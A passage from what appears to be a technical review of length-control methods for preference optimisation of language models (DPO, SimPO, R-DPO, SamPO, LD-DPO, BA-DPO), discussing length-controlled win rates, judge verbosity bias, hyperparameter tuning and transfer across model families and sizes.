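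The best value of LD-DPO's $\lambda$ differs between models, although $\lambda$ has no units and so ought to transfer more easily than the other methods' hyperparameters. Liu, Bai and colleagues found optima of 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and values 0.1 to 0.2 lower when they started from the base versions of these models. They define $1 - \lambda$ at the optimum as a model's length sensitivity and suggest that more capable models are less sensitive. That may be right, but their only way to measure sensitivity is to search for the best $\lambda$, which they did over ten values, so someone with a new model would have to run the same search.

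## How can we tell whether length control worked?

Researchers who say that a length-control method generalises can mean four different things:

- answers get shorter on every model;
- quality at equal length improves on every model;
- the same hyperparameters work on every model;
- methods keep the same ranking on every model.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a new SimPO run with scores that Meng and colleagues published for other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%. R-DPO's answers were 3% shorter than DPO's, but its rate was 48.0%, so it did not improve quality at equal length. SimPO's answers were 7% shorter than DPO's and its rate was 51.9%. RRHF, an older loss that averages over tokens, would rank best of the four on length alone because its answers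 were 15% shorter than DPO's, but its rate was only 37.9%.

Success after retuning is also weaker evidence of transfer than success with fixed settings. LD-DPO worked on several models, but its best discount ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. The ranking of methods can also differ between models. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback with many losses. On Llama, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%, R-DPO 19.5% and DPO 19.2%. On Qwen, R-DPO led with 19.3%, and SimPO (16.8%) fell behind DPO (17.2%). The three were within half a point of each other on Llama, so that order may be noise. The paper's main table gives no answer lengths, so it cannot show whether SimPO or R-DPO made answers shorter.

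### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

Much of the evidence about quality at equal length comes from AlpacaEval 2. For each prompt, a judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. GPT-4 Turbo is both the default judge and the default baseline. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, which a model can raise by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

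$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ the lengths of their answers to prompt $x$, and $s$ the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The model term measures general strength. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how closely the verdicts follow length, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The prompt term accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. In it, $\gamma_x$ (unrelated to SimPO's $\gamma$) is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how much this difficulty matters for each model.

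The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{WR}_{\text{LC}} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose that on one prompt the model and prompt terms add up to −0.2, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the regression predicts a 64% chance that the tested answer wins, compared with 45% without the length term.

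Setting the length term to zero assumes that the answers could have had equal length with nothing else changed. That is reasonable for padding, but if the additional words contain an explanation that the user needed, a shorter answer would have lost it, and the regression still treats the benefit as an effect of length. The correction can also be too small, because a model may write most on the prompts it handles worst, and its losses there would hide part of the judge's preference for longer answers. The prompt term only partly accounts for this, because it measures difficulty for the baseline. If a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the estimate is an extrapolation from very few comparisons at equal length.

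Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced one such failure. They truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the losses coincided with short answers. A weak penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$, now part of the benchmark, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A training method that mainly shortens a model's worst answers could inflate the corrected rate in the same way, though by less.

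Length correction removes most of the effect of ordinary style changes on win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to be detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers still scored eight points below the standard answers' 50%, either because they had lost useful content or because the correction was incomplete. Changing a one-sentence instruction moved the length-controlled rate by more than twice the gap between DPO and SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

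### Agreement with human rankings, and use in 2026

Dubois and colleagues checked their score against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is likely but not firmly established, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. A high correlation across models of very different strength is also weak evidence that the score can separate two losses applied to one model. *AERO* (2026) shows this difficulty on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts. After the benchmark's correction for length and markdown formatting, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the initial model ranked above two of the trained ones.

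*AERO* kept length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 as its main external test, and the benchmark remains common in 2026. Qu and colleagues and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) both use its length-controlled win rate as their primary metric. But the protocol now varies between papers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares answers with those of text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model. The correlation of 0.98 applies to the default judge and baseline, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a stronger reason for caution, which is that a "null model" that returns the same adversarially written text to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

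OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists the default judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and a user on the company's forum wrote that it had already gone offline on 26 March. Researchers will need a different judge for new results, and they will have to re-evaluate older methods with it before they can compare the two.

### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose comparing answers of similar length in the first place. They start from the question of what a judge likes about long answers. They assume that the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$, which determines whether it wins, has two parts:

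$$Q(z|x) \propto D(z|x) + H(z|x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length.

To test this, they varied one part while holding the other roughly constant, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers pasted three times were longer but contained no more information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Biased or illogical answers with similar information mass also lost. Among answers without such flaws, GPT-4's detailed ones beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. This judge seems to have rewarded extra content more than extra words. The experiments support the idea that both parts matter, but not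 the idea that they simply add up.

Hu and colleagues built their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, by having GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The benchmark compares each tested answer with a reference from the same band. They also asked people to judge answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different instructions, the last of which asked it to be detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows win rates in per cent.

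| Instruction | Humans, usual reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Humans, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

AdapAlpaca agreed with human judgement to within about one point. The length-controlled win rate estimates the outcome at equal length, so it should be compared with human votes on length-matched references. It differed from those votes by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is still worse than AdapAlpaca. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable, but they unfairly compare it with human votes on the usual reference, where the gap was 7 to 24 points. The people in this study also preferred the detailed answers when lengths differed, so the judge's preference for them was not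 merely a model error.

Hu and colleagues then compared Tulu 2 models before and after ordinary DPO. Answers became 39% to 45% longer, and the win rate rose on both benchmarks.

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval (raw) | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Most of DPO's gain remained when answers were matched by length. So for all three model sizes, even plain DPO, which has no length control, improves quality over the SFT model at equal length. To show that a length-control method adds anything, researchers need to compare it with plain DPO as well as the SFT model. Some of the remaining gain may come from length, because the length bands are rather wide. The 7B model's answers averaged 204 words before DPO and 283 after, and both averages fall in the 200 to 400 band.

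### A change of judge can look like a failure of transfer

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how five judge models respond to padding. It used 50 questions, each with a base answer and an expanded version that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. Base answers averaged 64 words and expanded answers 178. An unbiased judge should rate each pair a tie. The verbosity bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, so it runs from −1 to +1.

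If a length-control method removed only this kind of padding, one could predict how its answers would fare against the padded ones. With ties counted as half a win, the shorter answers' win rate is 50% minus half the bias:

| Judge | Verbosity bias, simple prompt | Implied win rate of the shorter answers | Verbosity bias, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 28% | +0.46 |
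| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 30% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 38% | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 52% | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 56% | +0.06 |

The same change in behaviour would count as a clear loss under the Llama judge and a slight win under Claude. A researcher who tested a method on one model family with one judge and on another family with a different judge could therefore mistake the effect of changing judges for a success or failure of transfer.

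The negative values are uncertain. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no bias, although its gap to Llama is too large to dismiss. The bias also depended on the judge's instructions. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, the bias of GPT-4o and Claude turned positive. He ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. Content still affected all five judges' choices. In 25 further pairs, he cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges picked the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

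Length-controlled AlpacaEval can remove part of the difference between judges if researchers refit $\phi_{m,b}$ for each one, but the scores still shift. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, an older GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The ranking of the five models they tested stayed the same, but most of them were much further apart than competing length-control methods usually are.

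Judges may also favour models trained on their own output. Tsai and colleagues cite an average bias score of about 24% when the same model generates the data and judges the results, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge are different models from the same family. Changing the model that labels the preference pairs while keeping the same judge can therefore alter a result for reasons unrelated to length.

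### What a paper should report

Answer length should be reported with both a mean and a measure of spread. A method that cut necessary steps from proofs but left padding in answers to simple questions could produce the same mean as one that cut the padding and kept the steps. Characters or words are better units than tokens when the models use different tokenisers. Borisov and colleagues measure how far each answer exceeds the length of a minimal correct one, and report the median excess for each type of prompt because a few extremely long answers can distort a mean. Their measure counts any answer shorter than the minimal correct one as having zero excess, so it would not show that a model had become too terse.

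Raw and length-controlled win rates are most useful together. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, R-DPO's raw rate was 1.7 points below DPO's while its length-controlled rate hardly differed, which suggests that R-DPO mainly removed length that the judge had rewarded. SimPO matched DPO's raw rate with shorter answers, and its length-controlled rate was 3.7 points higher. Papers should name the judge's exact version, its instructions and the baseline, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second judge, as *S-SPPO* (2026) does on AlpacaEval 2 and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does on Arena-Hard-v2. Publishing the individual verdicts also helps. For example, Arena-Hard-v2's length control only changes how the benchmark combines existing verdicts, so others could apply it later without running the judge again.

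Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, do not need a judge. They are useful for testing length control only if the model has to write out its solution, since a multiple-choice score may not change when explanations get shorter. Repeated training runs are needed to tell small differences in any of these scores from noise.

Human judgement is still needed for open-ended answers, but it needs the same care about length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between a model from NVIDIA and chatbots trained by various AI systems. NVIDIA's model led the chatbot trained by a system called Astra by 93 rating points, but the two were level after adjusting for style, which includes length. Small human studies are also noisy. When Soumik and a volunteer each chose between markdown and plain versions of the same 30 answers, they agreed only 53% of the time.

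## Does a method that works on one model family work on another?

Lu and colleagues trained two open models on the same UltraFeedback pairs with several losses, and the methods ranked differently on each. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO all beat DPO on length-controlled win rate. On Tulu2-13B-SFT, only SamPO beat DPO, and SimPO scored lower than the model it started from.

| | Llama3-8B-Instruct, win rate (%) | Tokens | Tulu2-13B-SFT, win rate (%) | Tokens |
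|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.92 | 421 | 9.99 | 262 |
| DPO | 23.20 | 422 | 15.02 | 372 |
| R-DPO | 27.44 | 377 | 13.40 | 250 |
| SimPO | 31.29 | 375 | 7.84 | 336 |
| SamPO | 32.01 | 375 | 17.60 | 339 |

All three methods shortened answers relative to DPO on both model families. On Llama3, each cut length by about 11%. On Tulu2, R-DPO cut it by a third and the other two by about a tenth. Only SamPO's gain in quality at equal length carried over, and its lead over DPO shrank from 8.8 points to 2.6.

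The Llama3 result is odd because DPO had not lengthened that model's answers, so the three methods had no added length to control. They left answers about a tenth shorter than the starting model's, but their win rates still rose by 4 to 9 points. Either Meta's model was already too verbose, or these losses improved it in ways unrelated to length.

The contrast should not be attributed to model family, because the two models also differ in size and earlier post-training. Tulu2 is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2, so in one sense both belong to the same family. Lu and colleagues also used different learning rates, $10^{-6}$ for Tulu2 and $4\times10^{-7}$ for Llama3, and a lower rate normally changes a model less. DPO raised Llama3's win rate by only 0.3 points, so its answers may have kept their length because that run hardly changed how the model answers open-ended prompts, rather than because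 Meta's preference training had made the length stable.

SimPO probably failed on Tulu2 because of its settings. For Llama3, Lu and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the values that SimPO's developers had tuned for that model. For Tulu2, they kept $\beta$ but set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which the developers had chosen for Mistral-Instruct, and used twice the Mistral learning rate. SimPO has no reference model to limit the effect of overly large updates. The run also lowered Tulu2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41% to 30%, so the damage was not limited to length. These borrowed settings failed on Tulu2, but a search on Tulu2 might have found others that work.

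### SimPO on Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2

Meng and colleagues compared families more evenly. They used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are close in size, and trained a base and an instruct version of each. In the base setting, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on example conversations themselves, while in the instruct setting they started from the developer's finished chat model. The win rates in this table are length-controlled except in the last column.

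| Starting model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO | Lead in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

SimPO outperformed DPO in all four settings, so its advantage held across these two families. R-DPO's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.3 points, with no clear pattern by family.

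SimPO's advantage in quality held across settings, but its answers were not consistently shorter than DPO's. In three of the four settings, its lead over DPO was larger in raw win rate than in length-controlled win rate, which suggests that its answers were longer. Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. On Llama-3-Instruct, answers averaged 1,837 characters for DPO and 1,825 for SimPO, down from 1,899 before training.

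The same split is sharper in Gemma 2, a Google model. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.1% to 72.4%, and users' votes on Chatbot Arena moved the model from 36th to 25th place. Its answers also grew by 17%, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters. The gain is measured against the starting model, so it includes whatever ordinary preference training on the same data would have added. Meng and colleagues also switched to a stronger reward model for labelling the pairs. The results are therefore good evidence that the whole recipe works on a third family, but they provide little evidence about length control.

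For these results, Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately on every model, trying four learning rates. They also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, three of $\beta$ and four of $\alpha$ for R-DPO, and two of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. A full grid would mean 12 runs for DPO and 48 each for R-DPO and SimPO on every starting model. They reported the best result for each baseline. This is much fairer to the baselines than the practice in most papers in the field, but it gives SimPO four times as many settings to choose from as DPO, and it cannot show that one setting works across models.

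The base and instruct settings also used different data. For the base models, the pairs were UltraFeedback's own answers. Meng and colleagues had each instruct model write five new answers to every prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst. A difference between base and instruct in their table may therefore come from the models or the data.

The training data seem to matter a great deal. SimPO scored 44.7% on Llama-3-Instruct when Meng and colleagues trained it, but 31.3% when Lu and colleagues retrained it on the original UltraFeedback answers. Most of the gap comes from training rather than evaluation, because the published SimPO model scored 43.4% in Lu and colleagues' evaluation. Both teams used the same loss, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and starting model, but Lu and colleagues used different preference pairs and a learning rate less than half the original. Together these changes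 lowered SimPO's score by 12 points, more than its lead over DPO in either paper. DPO's score fell even more, from 40.3% to 23.2%.

### Base and instruct versions of three models

Liu, Bai and colleagues compare base and instruct models more cleanly, because they used the same UltraFeedback pairs for both. They tested LD-DPO and competing methods on Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The table shows how DPO lengthened AlpacaEval 2 answers, then how each method's length-controlled win rate (in points) and answer length differed from DPO's.

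| Starting model | Tokens before and after DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 → 266 | +0.9, −26% | +0.6, −8% | +2.1, −3% | +3.7, −22% |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 → 487 | +0.8, −5% | +0.9, −3% | +0.6, −1% | +2.7, −8% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 → 235 | −0.4, −34% | −2.6, −17% | +2.0, −15% | +4.2, −39% |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 → 393 | +0.9, −19% | −1.1, −5% | +0.6, −6% | +3.8, −22% |
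| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 → 204 | −1.4, −18% | +1.9, −11% | +0.7, −8% | +1.9, −24% |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 → 437 | +3.2, −16% | −0.5, −2% | +1.4, −9% | +5.3, −19% |

On these prompts, every method produced shorter answers than DPO on all six models, although the difference for SamPO on Llama2-13B-Chat was three tokens. This did not hold on MT-Bench, where DPO shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers from 359 to 321 tokens, and both SimPO (352) and SamPO (343) produced longer answers than DPO. SamPO's answers were also longer than DPO's on Llama2-13B-Chat. Even the simplest kind of transfer, producing shorter answers than DPO on every model, therefore depends on the test prompts.

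Earlier post-training affects the results as much as family does. The base models started with win rates between 6.6% and 8.4%, and the instruct models between 23.5% and 38.3%. With the same penalty throughout, R-DPO did worse than DPO on the base versions of Llama3 and Qwen2 but better on the instruct versions. SimPO was 3.3 points ahead of R-DPO on Qwen2-Base but 3.8 points behind it on Qwen2-Instruct. Someone who tested only Llama3-Instruct and Qwen2-Base might well have reported that R-DPO works on Llama and fails on Qwen.

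Post-training by the developer did not prevent answers from growing longer either. DPO added 68 tokens to the answers of the base Llama3 and 67 to those of the instruct version. It added 31 tokens for base Qwen2 and 64 for instruct, and 46 for base Llama2 and 35 for instruct. The relative growth was smaller for the instruct versions of both Llama models, mainly because their answers were already about twice as long. Answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct grew by 21% here, although they had kept their length in the test by Lu and colleagues. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that Meta's preference training had made the model immune to lengthening.

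LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all six models, but it also had an advantage in tuning. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of its discount $\lambda$ on each model, while their training details list a single setting for each competitor: $\beta = 0.1$ for R-DPO and SamPO, $\alpha = 0.05$ for R-DPO, and $\beta = 2$ with $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. The best discount ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the instruct models and was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower on their base versions. It therefore differed at least as much between base and instruct versions of a model as between Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the difference was 0.1.

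Some of LD-DPO's lead could be due to luck in the search. Lu and colleagues repeated one run of a SamPO variant with three random seeds and got length-controlled win rates of 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%, a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If ten runs differed only by noise of that size, the best would beat the mean by about 0.9 points on average. LD-DPO beat DPO by more than that, by 1.9 to 5.3 points, so most of the improvement is probably real. Its lead over well-tuned competitors is less certain. On Qwen2-Base, LD-DPO scored 12.14% and SimPO 12.08%, even though SimPO was tried only once.

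Liu, Bai and colleagues argue that weaker models are more sensitive to length. To support this, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, with and without the longer answer's extra tokens. Leaving out the extra tokens raised the average gap by 19.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat and 18.4 for Llama3-8B-Instruct when the chosen answer was longer, and lowered it by 14.0 and 13.7 when the rejected answer was longer. The differences between the two models, 7% and 2%, seem too small to explain why the best discount was 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and some of them may come from the models' different tokenisers.

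### One starting model, three results

Three of these papers start from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared with family, size and earlier post-training held constant. The last three columns show leads over DPO in length-controlled win rate.

| Test | Preference pairs | Change in length under DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Written by the model itself | −3% | +0.8 | +4.4 | – |
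| Lu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 0% | +4.2 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues | UltraFeedback | +21% | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

On the same model, SimPO's lead varies by 9 points and SamPO's by 8 under different procedures. In the paper by Liu, Bai and colleagues, which used the same procedure on different models, SimPO's lead varied by 4.5 points and SamPO's by 1.5. Comparing a Llama result from one paper with a Qwen result from another therefore probably reflects differences in procedure more than differences between the models.

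The Llama-3-Base experiments come closer still to a replication. Both Meng and colleagues and Liu, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same collection of conversations, then trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Both used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO, with learning rates of $6\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ respectively. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points for Meng and colleagues but lost by 2.6 for Liu, Bai and colleagues. Liu, Bai and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs instead of 128, so their model received about four times as many updates. They also ran the SFT stage for three epochs instead of one and used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Any of these differences might have reversed the result. The number of updates is a plausible cause because nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model near its starting point, but nobody has tested this directly.

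### The same settings on Qwen and Llama

*BA-DPO* contains the best test here of fixed settings. It compares methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three training runs for each. Both models were first trained with SFT on preferred answers from MultiPref, then on the same human judgments.

The method the paper is named after is somewhat like R-DPO, except that the size of the correction is learned during training. An answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in its pair. When a pair has a long answer, the loss adds a learned constant to the margin if the long answer won and subtracts it if the long answer lost. The constant is a log-odds bonus for being long, so the model doesn't have to learn that part of the annotators' preference.

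The paper reports answer length and a "held-out gap". The gap is a model's accuracy, using its implicit reward, in predicting new human judgments on pairs of answers that clearly differ in length, minus its accuracy on the other pairs. A positive gap indicates that the model has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers, and a negative gap indicates that it has come to favour short ones.

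| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared constant | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

R-DPO behaved much the same on both models. It removed 77% of DPO's added length on Qwen and 89% on Llama, and overcorrected by almost the same amount on both. The penalty was lowered to 0.005 after a trial run at 0.02, which *BA-DPO* gives as the published value, shortened Qwen's answers to 138 tokens. The new value then worked on Llama without another search. This fits the earlier argument that the right $\alpha$ depends mainly on how long the answers in the data are, since both models trained on the same answers.

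SamPO did worse than in either of the other papers. On Qwen its answers were 9% longer than DPO's, and on Llama the two methods' answer lengths were indistinguishable (383 ± 3 tokens against 378 ± 5). Model size and training method changed along with the family, because the smaller model had all its weights trained and the larger one used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Both models were also trained on data that had not been used to develop SamPO. SamPO did fail to shorten answers on these models, but these differences make it unclear why.

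BA-DPO's correction was the most consistent, removing 45% of the added length on Qwen and 50% on Llama. It also removed 48% on Mistral-7B, but with a margin of error of 29 points, and that test did not include R-DPO or SamPO. The learned constant was about 0.8 for Qwen, 0.7 for Llama and 0.6 for Mistral. A new tokeniser should hardly affect the method, because it compares word counts and expresses the correction in log-odds.

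The method learns its correction, but it still needs some tuning because its results depend on the model's learning rate. In another experiment on Qwen, it had to counteract annotators' planted preference for women's names in signatures. It removed 93% of the effect when trained with LoRA, but only 72% after a fourfold increase in the model's learning rate, because the model absorbed the preference faster than the constant could grow.

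These results all concern answer length and the preference for it. *BA-DPO* reports no length-controlled win rate, and the reward model it used as a judge ranked the Llama models roughly in order of answer length. It remains unknown whether the shorter answers from R-DPO or BA-DPO were also better at equal length.

### How much of the gap is tuning?

Lu and colleagues trained most methods for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, but gave SimPO only one epoch, because it collapsed with a small $\beta$ and three epochs. They also ran SamPO for one epoch on Llama3-8B-Instruct at several values of $\beta$:

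| $\beta$ | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.1 | 317 |
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 29.1 | 420 |
| 0.3 | 28.5 | 422 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 424 |

After one epoch at the standard $\beta$ of 0.1, SamPO scored 29.1%, below SimPO's 31.3%, also after one epoch. SamPO's narrow win in the main comparison therefore depended on its longer training. The single epoch of SamPO also left answers about the same length, at 420 tokens compared with 421 before training.

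Changing $\beta$ alone moved the length by a quarter and the win rate by 6.4 points, which is more than the 4.6 points that separated SamPO from R-DPO in the main comparison. A small $\beta$ gave SamPO its shortest answers, whereas Park and colleagues had found that it made ordinary DPO's answers longer. DPO might also have scored higher on Llama3 with another $\beta$. If so, the 4 to 9 points by which the length-control methods beat it are partly due to a weak baseline.

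Careful tuning tends to help plain DPO. In their grid search, Meng and colleagues found that six other alternatives to DPO, most of them not designed to control length, had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four settings. They suspect that earlier papers tuned their baselines too little. Lu and colleagues also found that DPO beat every alternative on Tulu2 except SamPO and its iterative version.

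The leads also shrink when someone other than a method's developers runs it. SimPO's average lead over DPO was 5.0 points across the four settings of Meng and colleagues, but about zero across the six models of Liu, Bai and colleagues. SamPO's was 5.7 points on the two models in its own paper and 1.2 on those six. R-DPO, a competitor in both of the larger comparisons, had an average lead below one point in each. None of these averages is a neutral estimate, because developers search hard for settings that suit their own method and have little reason to do so for a rival's. For a new model and a modest search for settings, it seems most reasonable to expect a lead between the developers' figure and the rivals', which for SimPO means anywhere from about zero to 5 points.

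## Does model size change the effect?

Nearly all the models compared so far have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and comparisons across a wider range of sizes also varied the model family and training method. A proper test would train several sizes of one family on the same data with the same loss. Researchers have tested DPO's length bias this way in small models, but they have done much less to test the methods meant to reduce that bias, and the best-known result concerns mathematics rather than length.

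### Length and implicit reward in three sizes of Pythia

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR. After SFT on the same task, they trained each model on the preference pairs for one epoch with DPO or one of two related losses, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

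To find out how closely the implicit reward followed length, they had each trained model write new answers and fitted the regression

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}|x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(i)}|x^{(i)})} = \hat\gamma\,|y^{(i)}| + \epsilon^{(i)}.$$

The left side is the implicit reward of answer $i$ without the factor $\beta$. The slope $\hat\gamma$ is the change in log-ratio for each extra token, and $\epsilon^{(i)}$ is the part of the log-ratio that length does not explain. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model size and checkpoint and compared $R^2$, the share of the variance that length explains.

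Length accounted for more of the variance in weaker models, with the clearest difference between the 1B model and the other two. At every size, $R^2$ was also higher when a small KL budget kept the model close to its reference during training. From these findings, the researchers hypothesised that a tightly constrained model relies on simple features.

However, $R^2$ is a proportion and does not measure how long the answers are. A run with a small KL budget can have a high $R^2$ and still produce short answers, because length explains a large share of a small implicit reward. Park and colleagues found the longest answers in runs with a small $\beta$, which have the largest KL budgets.

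Part of the size effect may come from how far each model moved from its reference, rather than from its capacity. At the same $\beta$, the 1B model moved much further than the larger models did. In any trained model's own answers, length is linked to implicit reward, and the link strengthens as the model moves further from its reference. For small changes, the variance of the token log-ratios is about twice their mean. If summaries average 38 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, as in TL;DR, and the token log-ratios are independent, length would explain about 5% of the variance in implicit reward at a mean log-ratio of 0.02 and about 20% at a mean of 0.1. Model sizes are therefore comparable only at equal KL. The same calculation predicts a lower $R^2$ for small KL budgets, but Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite, so their KL result is better evidence for the hypothesis than their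 size result.

Moving further from the reference model could also make a small model's answers longer. Rafailov and colleagues point out that when the reference model has already been trained on the chosen answers, the average log-ratio of those answers is roughly a negative KL divergence, so it becomes more negative as the model moves away. In the earlier worked example, negative log-ratios made DPO give more weight to pairs with a long chosen answer. A 1B model that moves further would then be pushed more strongly towards long answers. This link is an inference that the Pythia experiments did not test.

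The quality of small models also fell sooner during training. The 1B model showed over-optimisation almost immediately, meaning that its win rate fell as it moved further from the reference model. The 6.9B model was less prone to this. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models larger than 6.9B.

### R-DPO at a single size

In the Pythia study, Rafailov and colleagues tested R-DPO only at 2.8B, so their results cannot show whether the benefit of a length penalty changes with model size. At 2.8B, R-DPO improved the length-corrected win rate but did not stop over-optimisation. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, with or without the penalty, and they suspect that the penalty may make the decline worse.

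In runs with low KL, R-DPO did worse than plain DPO, possibly because shortening answers also moves a model away from its reference, which leaves less of a small KL budget for improving the content. If so, a length penalty does the most harm where $R^2$ was highest. A run at 1B would have been a harder test, since that model relied on length the most.

### A reversal on school mathematics

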